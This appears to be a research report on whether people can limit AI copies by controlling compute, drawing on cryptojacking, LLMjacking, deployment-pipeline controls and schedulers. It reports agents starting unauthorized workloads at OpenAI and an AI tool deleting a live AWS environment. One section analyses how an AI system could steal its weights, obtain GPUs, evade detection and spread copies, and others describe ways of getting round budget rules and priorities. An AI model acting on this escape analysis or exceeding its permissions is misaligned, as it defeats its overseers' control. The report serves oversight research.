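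OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the activity and paused some training of models meant for release. It removed shared credentials, isolated risky workloads more strictly and added independent barriers so that one failure would not give access to the whole system. It also expanded monitoring of models' reasoning and actions and began writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

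## Cryptocurrency mining on stolen cloud accounts

Thieves have been taking computing power from cloud customers for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing the calculations that keep a digital currency's records secure, in return for new coins. It needs little besides processors and electricity, so a thief who gets into a cloud account can start making money within minutes while the victim gets the bill. Security companies call this cryptojacking. It is the best-documented case of software running without the consent of whoever pays for the machines, which makes it the nearest precedent for an AI system that acquires computing power without permission. People carried out nearly all the known cases, although an experimental AI agent from researchers affiliated with Alibaba reportedly mined cryptocurrency too.

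### What the providers have measured

Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) examined 50 recently compromised machines on Google's cloud. Intruders had used 43 of them (86 percent) for mining. In 58 percent of the cases with a known timeline, the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in. The report concluded that the attacks were scripted and that stopping one by hand is "nearly impossible".

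The fastest break-in came about 30 minutes after a customer put a vulnerable machine online, and 40 percent of the machines were compromised in under eight hours. Google inferred that attackers scan its whole range of internet addresses instead of choosing particular companies. The sample is small and includes only break-ins that Google knew about, so it can't show how many cloud machines attackers take over in total or how long unnoticed miners run.

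Mining remained the most common motive in Google's later figures. It accounted for 65 percent of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024). In late 2025, attackers were installing miners about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework became public, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

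According to the same report, intruders went after data in 73 percent of the cloud break-ins handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They hijacked infrastructure in only 5 percent, mainly to attack other targets. This doesn't mean that mining has collapsed since 2024, because companies probably call in outside investigators more often for stolen customer records than for an unexpected bill, and Mandiant's cases come from many providers.

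AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, in which an intruder used stolen credentials with nearly the powers of an administrator. Miners were running within ten minutes. The intruder looked up how many machines the victim's quotas allowed, then set up 14 groups of automatically scaled machines, each with a target of 20 and a maximum of 999, for a combined maximum of 13,986. The intruder configured some of the groups to use GPU machines of the kind that engineers use for machine learning. After using up what autoscaling could provide, the intruder launched more machines directly to consume the rest of the quota.

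The intruder set the autoscaler's maximum, so the quota was the effective limit. AWS emphasizes that the intruder used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in its service. It does not report how many customers paid for the mining or how much they lost.

### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves have more recently begun to steal paid access to AI models, which is called LLMjacking (from "large language model"). The thief uses the victim's key to send requests to a model, and the provider runs the model and bills the victim. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes an organized trade in which criminals find poorly protected access points, check that they work and resell the access. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that one underground marketplace sells such access over the chat services Telegram and Discord and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

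Bills from stolen AI access can be much larger than those from an ordinary mining case. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a top figure of $1 million. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transportation companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). These are the worst cases known to investigators, and the typical loss may be far smaller.

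Attackers continue to mine cryptocurrency. In *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (July 2026), Fadilpašić reported that they were doing so through hijacked AI gateways, which are programs that pass a company's requests to AI models.

### Why stolen computing power pays

*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang 2022) gives the best-known estimate of what mining costs the victim. Researchers at Sysdig studied TeamTNT, a criminal group that may be a single person. They found ten of its wallets, which had received about 40 coins of Monero, a currency that is hard to trace and that ordinary processors can mine. At April 2022 prices the coins were worth $8,100, or about $200 each. The researchers tested many types of AWS machine and found that mining one coin cost a median of $11,000. On that basis, TeamTNT's coins had cost its victims about $430,000, or $53 for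 every dollar mined.

Nobody would do this at market prices. A miner who rented the machines would pay $11,000 for a coin worth $200 and lose 98 cents of every dollar spent. If *p* is the hourly rent of a machine and *r* is the value of the coins it mines in an hour, the paying miner earns *r* − *p*, which is negative. A thief pays no rent and earns *r* − *c*, where *c* is the hourly cost of getting and keeping access. Since *r* is *p*/53, theft pays whenever

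*c* < *p*/53.

Scripts make *c* very small because a thief can use the same one on thousands of machines. TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 systems in one campaign.

The $430,000 is what AWS would have charged for the work, not a total of actual bills. Some victims may have owned their machines and lost mostly electricity and speed. The researchers probably missed some wallets, but including them would raise both the number of coins and the cost, leaving the ratio about the same. The price of Monero affects the ratio more. If the price doubled and mining a coin took as much work as before, the victim's cost would fall to about $27 per dollar mined.

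Reselling stolen access to AI models is worth more to the thief than mining. A reseller who charged half the official price would collect 50 cents for every dollar on the victim's bill, compared with about 1.9 cents from mining.

### What ends a theft

Theft of computing power usually ends when somebody notices the bill or the unusual activity, or when the thief runs out of machines to take.

Billing alarms are the simplest defense. The customer sets a threshold, and software sends a warning when spending passes it. The alarm can only be as fast as the billing data, and somebody still has to act. If the thief spends *s* dollars an hour, the threshold is *A*, the data are *d* hours old and the response takes *h* hours, the loss is roughly

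*A* + *s*(*d* + *h*).

Suppose a thief runs up $100,000 a day in charges, or $4,167 an hour, and the billing alert is set at $1,000. If the billing data are eight hours old and an engineer needs two more hours to cancel the key, the company loses about $43,000. Halving the alert threshold would save only $500. If software detected the usage within 15 minutes and canceled the key immediately, the loss would be about $2,000. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) recommends alerts on high resource consumption, which do not have to wait for the billing system.

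Quotas limit how fast the loss grows, but they don't stop it. AWS's p4d.24xlarge, a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, has 96 vCPUs and costs $32.77 an hour. A quota of 1,920 vCPUs would let a thief run 20 of these machines, which would cost the victim $655 an hour, or about $15,700 a day. A thief who sends requests to a hosted model launches no machines in the victim's account, so the customer needs a separate limit on requests or spending.

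A shortage of machines can also stop a thief. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder in an AWS account who tried five times on November 28, 2025, to launch a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Every attempt failed because AWS had none available. The intruder then launched a p4d.24xlarge, apparently to train a model or resell the computing power, but shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. The machine time cost less than $3.

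Behavioral detection looks for activity that is unusual for the account. In the 2025 mining campaign, AWS's software flagged credentials used from an unfamiliar place and for unusual commands. It also flagged connections to known mining sites. AWS engineers recognized the campaign when they saw similar activity in several customers' accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made. The software alerts the customer, who has to remove the machines or have other software do it, and this intruder had taken steps to slow the cleanup.

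The provider can also send an abuse notice, as Google Cloud does for mining, or suspend the account. Suspension is quick and complete, but it may shut down the victim's own services too, and a thief with other accounts can continue elsewhere. In 2021, Google described fraudsters who used free cloud credits to inflate view counts on YouTube. When its abuse team cut them off, they quickly moved to another Google program.

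Companies seldom publish how long detection took. The 22 seconds and the ten minutes measure the attackers' speed, and AWS gives no matching figure for the defenders. The longest known intrusions involve spying. Google Cloud describes one group that kept its access to a victim for more than two years and another that went undetected for at least 18 months. Both copied data and didn't need much computing power, so the victims had no unusual bill to notice. Mining at full speed on rented machines raises the next monthly invoice, so a customer who reads the invoice can notice it.

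### Would it work for an AI system?

These thefts show that a workload can run without the owner's consent, and that scripts can take over machines faster than anyone can object. They do not quite refute the premise that people control the machines, since the thieves are people. An AI system trying to run more copies of itself would face some obstacles that miners do not.

The first obstacle for an AI system is getting hold of its own weights. Mining software is public, but a company keeps the weights of its best models secret. The system would have to copy them out of the company's systems, or already have access to them. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them. The size of the files is a smaller problem, because a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the 500 gigabytes of a 250-billion-parameter model in about seven minutes.

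Hardware is a more lasting difficulty. A miner can use thousands of small machines because each one earns a little by itself, but a large model has to fit into the memory of a few GPUs with fast connections between them. The eight A100s the intruder got in November 2025 had 320 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 500-gigabyte model but enough for a version compressed to one byte per parameter. New accounts often have no GPU quota, so the AI system would need to break into an account that already had one, when the provider had machines available.

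Interruptions also do more harm to an AI system than to a mining operation. When a stolen machine shuts down, the miner keeps the coins already earned. If the machine lasts 20 minutes and the mining software takes 22 seconds to arrive, the miner can use about 98 percent of the time. An AI model that takes 15 minutes to copy and load has five minutes left, or 25 percent, and may lose any unfinished work.

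In other respects, the AI system is harder to detect than a cryptocurrency miner. Security teams can recognize mining by the sites it connects to and the programs it runs, but serving a language model is a normal business activity. At a company that already runs hundreds of copies of a model, one more looks like the rest. The eight-A100 machine costs $787 a day, which might not stand out on that company's bill.

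The AI system may also get more out of each machine than a miner does. At the ratio Lang found for ordinary processors, $787 of computing power would mine about $15 in coins, so a miner needs many machines to earn much, and using many machines attracts attention. A copy of a capable model could do valuable work on a single machine. Theft would also remove an economic limit on AI copies, because a copy on a stolen machine wouldn't have to earn the $787 a day needed to rent one.

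LLMjacking, the use of stolen keys to run hosted models, is an even easier route. An AI system could get a hosted model to work for it this way without moving weights or finding GPUs, because the provider supplies both. But the provider would keep control of the model and could cut off access by canceling the key.

Cryptocurrency mining on stolen cloud accounts is weakest as a precedent inside an AI developer, where the weights, GPUs and credentials are all in one place. OpenAI's agents had already started unauthorized workloads on one of the company's clusters in July 2026.

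Whether stolen machines could support a growing number of copies depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose each copy gains access to *a* suitable new machines a day, starts a copy on each, and runs for *T* days before somebody shuts it down. It then produces *aT* new copies on average, and the total grows only if

*aT* > 1.

Quotas, scarce GPUs and well-protected credentials reduce *a*, the rate at which each copy finds new machines, while detection reduces *T*, the time a copy lasts. If each copy finds one new machine every five days and lasts ten days, it produces two more, and the number of copies doubles with each generation. If each lasts only three days, it produces an average of 0.6, and the copies die out even though each still finds machines at the same rate.

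## Written rules and human sign-off in deployment pipelines

A thief with a stolen key can launch machines directly, bypassing the victim's own procedures. Employees usually have to send their changes through a deployment pipeline, where the company can block changes the cloud provider would allow, either through written rules or by requiring a colleague's sign-off.

### From an edited file to a running machine

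Suppose a company serves its model on one of AWS's eight-A100 machines, and an engineer wants to run a second copy. With infrastructure as code, the engineer edits a file in the company's code repository to change the number of machines from one to two. The repository records who made the change and when.

Software such as Terraform or AWS's CloudFormation then compares the file with the machines that exist and produces a plan, a list of everything it would have to create, change or destroy to make the two match. Here the plan has a single entry, one new machine. Plans are worth reading because a small edit can have a large effect. If the edit changes a setting that the software can't alter on a running resource, the software destroys the resource and builds a new one, which an engineer who looks only at the edited line may not expect.

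Automated tests come next. In a sample pipeline that AWS published, software tests small parts of the program, reviews the code for quality and security, and looks for known flaws in the outside code that the program uses. The pipeline then installs the program in a trial environment in one region and tests the whole system. If every test succeeds, it installs the program in a second trial environment that covers two regions. Many companies also have software check the computed plan against their written rules before anything goes live, and block any request that breaks a rule.

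In AWS's sample pipeline, a person has to approve the release. Amazon's own pipelines typically need less human attention at this stage. Inter Press Service's *At Amazon, it's a 'hands-off' approach to continuous integration and continuous deployment* quotes an AWS engineer who calls deployments "completely hands-off". Developers usually don't watch a change go live, though a colleague may have reviewed the code earlier.

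The pipeline can release the change gradually. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists several methods, including canary releases, in which a small share of users get the new version first, and feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and a faulty version fails every request it receives. If engineers take 15 minutes to notice, 250,000 requests fail when the version has gone to everybody, compared with 12,500 when it has gone to 5 percent of users.

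If something goes wrong, the last step is rollback, a return to the previous version. Software can start a rollback when an alarm goes off, without waiting for an engineer. Rollback won't restore a deleted database. The alarms mostly measure errors and delays, so an extra copy of a model that answers promptly won't set one off, even if no one at the company wanted it.

### A rule that refuses a request

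In policy-as-code, a short rule for GPU machines might look like this:

```
for each new machine in the plan:
    if the machine has GPUs and its owner field is blank:
        refuse "GPU machine has no named owner"
```

if monthly cost of all new GPU machines > $50,000:
    refuse "over the GPU budget"

otherwise allow
```

A machine that costs $32.77 an hour costs $23,922 if it runs all month (about 730 hours). The engineer's request for one more therefore passes if it names an owner. The pipeline would reject a request for three, which would cost $71,766 a month.

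DORA (2019), a Google Cloud research program on how companies build and release software, recommends a similar check. The check would block any change that raises computing or storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

Such rules can run in several places, and where they run determines which requests they check. For example, a pipeline can send its plan to Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program that evaluates rules, and then enforce the decision it returns. A rule in the pipeline does not affect someone who launches a machine from a laptop with a valid key.

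Kubernetes has a checkpoint called admission control. When a person or program asks to create a workload, Kubernetes checks the sender's identity and permissions, then applies the admission rules before the scheduler looks for a machine to run it. The rules apply whether the request comes from the pipeline or from someone's laptop. If the rules run in a separate program and that program doesn't respond, Kubernetes either rejects the request or lets it through, depending on a setting an administrator chose.

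The big cloud providers also offer organization-wide policies, which they enforce on all of a customer's accounts. AWS calls these service control policies, Microsoft offers Azure Policy, and Google offers the Organization Policy Service. An AWS policy can block a launch because of the machine type or a missing label, even when the request comes from an account's own administrator or a thief with that administrator's key. But it doesn't track a team's total spending, so a company might enforce the owner requirement through AWS and the budget in its pipeline.

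### Rules compared with a colleague's approval

Software can apply a rule to a change in about a second, while a colleague may need ten minutes to read the change and may be in a meeting when it arrives. If 40 engineers each make five changes a day, reading them all at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours a day, the full-time work of about four people.

Rules are also more consistent, since the same request gets the same answer on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning. Unfortunately, a mistake in a rule is repeated just as consistently. Suppose an engineer wrote the GPU rule in 2024 and identified GPU machines by listing the AWS families P4 and P5. The newer P6 machines are not on the list, so the software will treat them as ordinary machines and allow any number of them until somebody corrects it.

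People handle cases that nobody foresaw better than written rules do, at least if they are paying attention. A colleague may know that the project ended last week, or may wonder why the billing team needs sixteen GPUs. The software has only the facts in the request and any other data the rule's author connected to it. If the rule checks only that the owner field isn't blank, a request with "test" in that field passes. To catch it, the author would have had to think of checking names against the staff directory.

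A sign-off also records the name of someone who can be asked about the decision. Regulators often require segregation of duties, meaning someone other than the author must approve a change. According to DORA, review by a teammate can satisfy this requirement without a separate committee. But if an AI agent writes a change and the engineer who requested it approves it, the record lists an author and an approver, although only one person took part. When a written rule approves a change, the approval traces back to whoever wrote the rule, who never saw the request and may have left the company.

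Splitting a request can defeat either kind of control. The example rule checks one plan at a time, so it refuses four machines in one request ($95,688 a month) but allows two requests for two machines each ($47,844). With a limit of *B* dollars per request, *n* requests can add up to *nB*. The remedy is to count what the team already has and refuse the request if

cost of GPU machines already running + cost of new ones > $50,000.

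An engineer could still spread the machines over several teams or accounts, or ask for an autoscaler that starts with two machines and may grow to ten. Two machines cost $47,844 a month and ten cost $239,221, so the rule should count the autoscaler's maximum. A human reviewer can also miss a split request, especially if the parts go to different people. Software can add up costs across hundreds of requests more easily than a reviewer can.

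Engineers now usually break large changes into small steps because these are easier to test and undo, not to avoid sign-off. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that traditional change management was built for large, infrequent changes, and smaller ones "flowed under the bar". A company that requires sign-off only for large changes may therefore find after a few years that hardly anything requires it.

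### Who may change the rules

Once software applies the budget to every request, the important human decision is whether to change the budget or exempt someone from it. Adding a zero to a $50,000 budget raises it to $500,000 and allows 20 machines instead of two. The edit will pass the usual automated tests because the new rule still works as software.

If the rules are in the same repository as the list of machines, one engineer can raise a limit and order the machines in a single change. Companies can prevent this by keeping the rules in a separate repository that only a few people can edit. They also have to restrict who can configure the pipeline, since anyone who can do so can remove the rule check.

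Companies also need exceptions, because an engineer repairing a service at three in the morning may need a machine that the rules forbid. Sentinel, a rule system for Terraform, has three levels of strictness. An advisory rule only produces a warning, a soft-mandatory rule stops the change unless an authorized person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory rule applies until somebody edits or removes it. Azure lets administrators exempt resources from a policy, with an optional expiry date. AWS's service control policies do not apply to the customer's management account, which controls the organization's other accounts, so that account's credentials need especially good protection.

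An exception without an expiry date is a standing approval. If managers grant two a week and never cancel any, 104 will be in force after a year, and the written budget will no longer show how much teams can spend.

AI agents may soon write the rules too. In a January 2026 forecast, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and Open Policy Agent, predicts that agents will turn broad requirements, such as compliance with the payment card industry's security standard, into executable rules and apply them (CNCF, 2026). It also expects agents to respond to new security flaws by adding emergency restrictions within limits that people have approved. A manager could then approve an instruction such as "keep GPU spending reasonable" while an agent decided how many machines that allows.

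Who decides the rules matters for the compute-based check, which is the claim that people limit AI copies by controlling access to computing power. A company's staff can control its machines without looking at individual requests, as long as they decide what the rules allow. If agents can raise the limits or grant exceptions, the staff have given up that control too.

### Evidence on approval by outsiders

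Many companies send important changes for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that made the change. The best-known research on whether this helps is DORA's. *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. It uses cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar cases, to divide teams into low, medium, high and elite performers based on how often they release changes, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of their changes fail. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, fewer than 15 percent of changes failed in elite teams, compared with 46 to 60 percent in low-performing ones.

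DORA found that respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation, which its data also supported, is that extra approvals slow everything down, so teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. Companies often add approvals after an outage, and DORA warns that this probably makes things worse. Respondents with a clear process for getting changes approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

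The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks, because speed accounts for most of DORA's definition of performance. An approval board delays releases almost by definition, which pushes a team toward the low group even if the board catches every bad change. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, treats the measures separately. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's finding that external approval was associated with slower releases and slower recovery but "had no correlation with change fail rate". The 2019 report describes the earlier result as a negative correlation with failure rates, which would mean that approvals were associated with fewer failures. This is probably an error, since it contradicts both the book and the report's own conclusion.

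The surveys also can't establish causation. Companies with fragile systems have more reason to set up a board, so boards might prevent many failures and still show no correlation with failure rates. And respondents estimated their own teams' performance. Other industry research has similar findings to DORA's, and similar weaknesses. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or failure rates, but that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability. The *2020 State of DevOps Report* from Puppet, which sells automation software, found the most effective change management at firms with more automation and less manual approval.

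The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analyzed more than one million technology changes that a sample of financial companies made in 2019, as King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Overall, 1.6 percent of the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major changes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes, and at some companies the board rejected none, according to HSF Kramer (2021), another law firm.

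A board that approves more than 90 percent of changes isn't necessarily a rubber stamp. If 3.8 percent of major changes cause incidents, a board that stopped exactly those would approve about 96 percent. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying. At the average rate, 1,000 major changes would cause 38 incidents, and such a board would have approved all the changes responsible. It might still have prevented other incidents by asking for corrections or moving a release to a quieter day. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that the boards may act more as "flight control" than as assurance. The FCA also found that companies with strong governance and risk management had more successful changes, so its review doesn't support dropping oversight.

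All of this research measures failures such as outages. A request for 80 GPUs that nobody needs, or for a copy of a model that nobody authorized, counts as a successful change if the machines work. DORA's findings are therefore fairly good evidence against using outside boards to prevent outages, but they provide little evidence about whether a person would refuse unwanted machines.

### Google's case against reading every line

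Instead of an outside board, DORA prefers to have a teammate read and approve the changed code. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google now argue that AI is making teammate review impractical as well. They write that engineering organizations aim to quadruple the number of code changes they produce, and that line-by-line review doesn't scale to four to ten times as much code. Reviewers who try to keep up will tire and start to rubber-stamp changes.

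A reviewer who spends two hours a day on eight changes has 15 minutes for each. With four times as many changes, the reviewer needs eight hours a day to keep spending 15 minutes on each, or can keep to two hours and give each less than four minutes. With ten times as many, the choice is between 20 hours a day and 90 seconds per change.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead. An engineer and an AI system would write a detailed specification together, and the engineer would approve it before any code exists. One agent would then write the code, and a separate agent would write the tests or review the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues insist on this separation because an agent that tests its own work may repeat its own misunderstanding. Separation helps less if both agents run on the same model, because they may then misread the specification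 in the same way.

Faster change also affects the later steps of the pipeline. Engineers often run a new version on a few machines for hours or days before releasing it widely, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect these waits to become bottlenecks. They propose rollouts that automatically speed up or slow down depending on how well the system is running. Rollback also becomes riskier, because returning to the version before a faulty change can remove dozens of later changes, possibly including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend turning off the faulty part with a feature flag or having AI quickly write a fix.

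Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how many faults reviewers miss as volume grows. Experiments on reviewers' attention could test this. They also assume that the amount of code will grow. A company could limit its code to what its staff can review, though its competitors might not.

CNCF's forecast gives manual review a larger role. It expects software to handle most decisions through ready-made templates, fixed rules and automatic recovery, while people would still review risky, complex or expensive ones, such as approving large budgets. CNCF calls this "strategic friction". Before each review, an agent would check the request against the company's rules, forecast its cost, and give the reviewer a risk score and a recommendation to proceed or stop. The review would be brief, and a person would remain accountable for the result.

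Google and CNCF agree that people should read less code and make fewer, larger decisions. CNCF's version depends heavily on the agent that prepares the risk score. A reviewer with five minutes and a recommendation to proceed will usually approve the request, and probably won't find anything the agent overlooked. CNCF bases its case on industry trends and conversations with engineering teams, and offers no trial in which brief reviews stopped bad requests.

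Line-by-line review was never very reliable either. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) describes major outages at seven organizations over five days in November 2026, which he attributes to systems that people had written, reviewed and tested the old way. At Microsoft, engineers had released a repair in July with a fault that appeared only under a certain kind of load, and the faulty code stayed in live use for more than three months. Woodruff fears that worse will happen if AI writes the code and nobody reads it. But one could equally conclude that reading code is a poor way to find such faults and that companies should spend the time on better tests.

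### The outages at Amazon

Amazon's experience in 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell what an AI tool contributed to an outage, and therefore which approval would have prevented it.

Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that part of AWS failed in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Kiro deleted and replaced a live environment through CloudFormation, the infrastructure-as-code tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". It also reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80 percent of developers to use Kiro every week.

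Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It replied that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting, and that the engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected.

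Both accounts of the cause can be correct. An AI tool made the change, and an overly broad role allowed it to. As Amazon points out, an engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, but the role was a standing approval somebody had granted with a person's habits in mind. It is unclear from Amazon's reply whether Kiro asked for permission to make this change and, if so, what the engineer saw before agreeing.

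Afterwards, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This could help if the reviewer sees the computed plan, because a plan to tear down an entire environment is hard to overlook. It will help less if the reviewer approves access for the afternoon without seeing what the tool does with it. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted that reference before staff met to discuss the outages. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned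 to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026). He also announced "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the retail system. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary measures for about 335 systems, including ordering and payments.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The company may have tightened approval for all changes to important systems, whichever tools engineers used, which would fit both its denial and Treadwell's note.

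If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a sign-off on AI-written code would not have applied, since a person made the change. A sign-off on every AI-assisted change would have applied only if the engineer mentioned that the idea came from an AI tool. A rule that limits how many customers one change can affect would apply in either case. Amazon admits that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have.

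By June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, was publicly skeptical of relying on human approval. He said that "humans are not terribly consistent" and argued that people approving an AI system's actions soon stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

A budget rule might also have solved a problem at Amazon. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude had cost the company $1.8 million, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day, so a limit of $50,000 a month would have stopped the project on its fifth day. The limit has to cover the model bill as well, because customers can pay for a hosted model by use without adding a machine to their plans, and the GPU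 rule above would probably have missed that spending.

Some Amazon teams had meanwhile been tracking how much AI their engineers used. In an October memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, senior engineers call measures such as token usage (the amount of text a model processes) "deeply flawed" and warn that treating them as targets could raise costs. An engineer whose manager wants more AI use has little reason to ask for a spending limit.

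## Automated scheduling and control of the data center

Once a change passes through the deployment pipeline, software decides which machine will run it. Software also decides how to power and cool the building and, increasingly, what to do when a machine breaks.

### How a scheduler places work

Schedulers do most of this work, too fast for people to follow. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that runs Google's own services and background jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Several of these clusters received more than 10,000 tasks a minute, where a task is one running copy of a program. If a person took ten seconds to approve each task, one such cluster would need about 1,700 people working at once.

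Borg and Kubernetes, which share some designers, both filter out unsuitable machines, score the rest and preempt other workloads if there is no room. The scoring formula can favor emptier machines, which spreads the work out, or fuller ones, which keeps some machines empty for large jobs.

Each workload also has a numeric priority. The scheduler generally takes the highest-priority workload from the queue first, and it preempts only workloads of lower priority. A preempted workload usually goes back into the queue and starts again when a machine is free.

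Borg doesn't let production tasks, such as those behind Google Search, preempt one another. Otherwise an evicted task could evict a slightly less important one, which could evict another, and so on.

Research clusters often use Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on university and government supercomputers. It can calculate priority from several factors, each between 0 and 1, which administrators weight:

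priority = *w*₁ × waiting time + *w*₂ × fair share + *w*₃ × job size + …

The fair-share factor falls as a team uses more than its allotted part of the cluster. Suppose waiting time has a weight of 1,000 and fair share a weight of 10,000. A job from a heavy user with a fair-share factor of 0.2 scores 3,000 even after it has waited long enough to earn all 1,000 points for waiting. A new job from a light user with a factor of 0.5 scores 5,000 and goes first.

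Slurm jobs also normally have a time limit, and Slurm ends any job that exceeds it. Time limits let Slurm fit short jobs into gaps before a large one is due to start. They also mean that permission to use the machines expires, whereas a rented cloud machine keeps running until somebody stops it.

### Three jobs on two machines

Suppose a company has two machines, A and B, with eight GPUs each. An administrator has defined three priority levels and set the scheduler to favor emptier machines, which is the Kubernetes default. Three engineers each submit a job: a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model), a batch job that labels old documents, and a new copy of the company's customer-service model.

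| Time | Job that arrives | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Fine-tuning: priority 200, four GPUs | Fine-tuning | Empty |
| 09:10 | Batch job: priority 100, four GPUs | Fine-tuning | Batch job |
| 10:00 | Model copy: priority 1,000, eight GPUs | Fine-tuning | Model copy |
| 10:01 | Batch job returns from the queue | Fine-tuning and batch job | Model copy |

At 09:00 both machines are empty and have the same score, and the scheduler happens to choose A. At 09:10 both still have room for the batch job, but B gets the better score because it is emptier.

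The model copy needs eight GPUs on one machine. Eight are free at 10:00, but four are on A and four on B, so neither machine passes the filter. Stopping either of the other jobs would make room, and the scheduler stops the batch job because it has the lower priority. A minute later the batch job starts again on A. If it last saved its progress at 09:45, it has lost 15 minutes of work on four GPUs, or one GPU-hour, worth about $4 at the rental price of an eight-A100 machine.

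Nobody chose a machine for any of these jobs or approved the interruption. The administrator had set the priorities, perhaps months earlier, and each engineer had picked one from the list. The interruption also depended on the scoring rule. If the administrator had told the scheduler to favor fuller machines, the batch job would have joined the fine-tuning run on A at 09:10, B would have stayed empty for the model copy, and no job would have been interrupted.

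Anyone who can assign priority therefore has some power over other people's work. Kubernetes' documentation warns that a malicious user could submit workloads at the highest priority and push out everyone else's, and it recommends limiting who may use each level. Without such a limit, an unauthorized copy of a model at priority 1,000 would take a machine from an authorized batch job at priority 100.

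Large AI jobs only partly fit this procedure. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the systems now used for language models were adapted from systems for general cloud workloads. A training run that spans several machines usually can't start until it has all of them. If two runs need four machines each and the cluster has six, a scheduler that hands out machines one at a time could give three to each run and leave both waiting indefinitely. Slurm avoids this by allocating all of a job's machines together, and companies can add software to Kubernetes that does the same.

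Cloud providers also sell preemptible machines to their customers. Azure's Spot machines cost less because Microsoft can take them back when it needs the capacity. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) describes other Azure services that balance capacity, availability and price across large deployments. The customer sets preferences, and software chooses among the machines on offer.

### Cooling under automatic control

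Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's fans, pumps and chillers must keep up with whatever the scheduler starts. Engineers measure the extra energy this takes with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole site / energy used by the computing equipment.

A site with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 percent more energy than its computers do.

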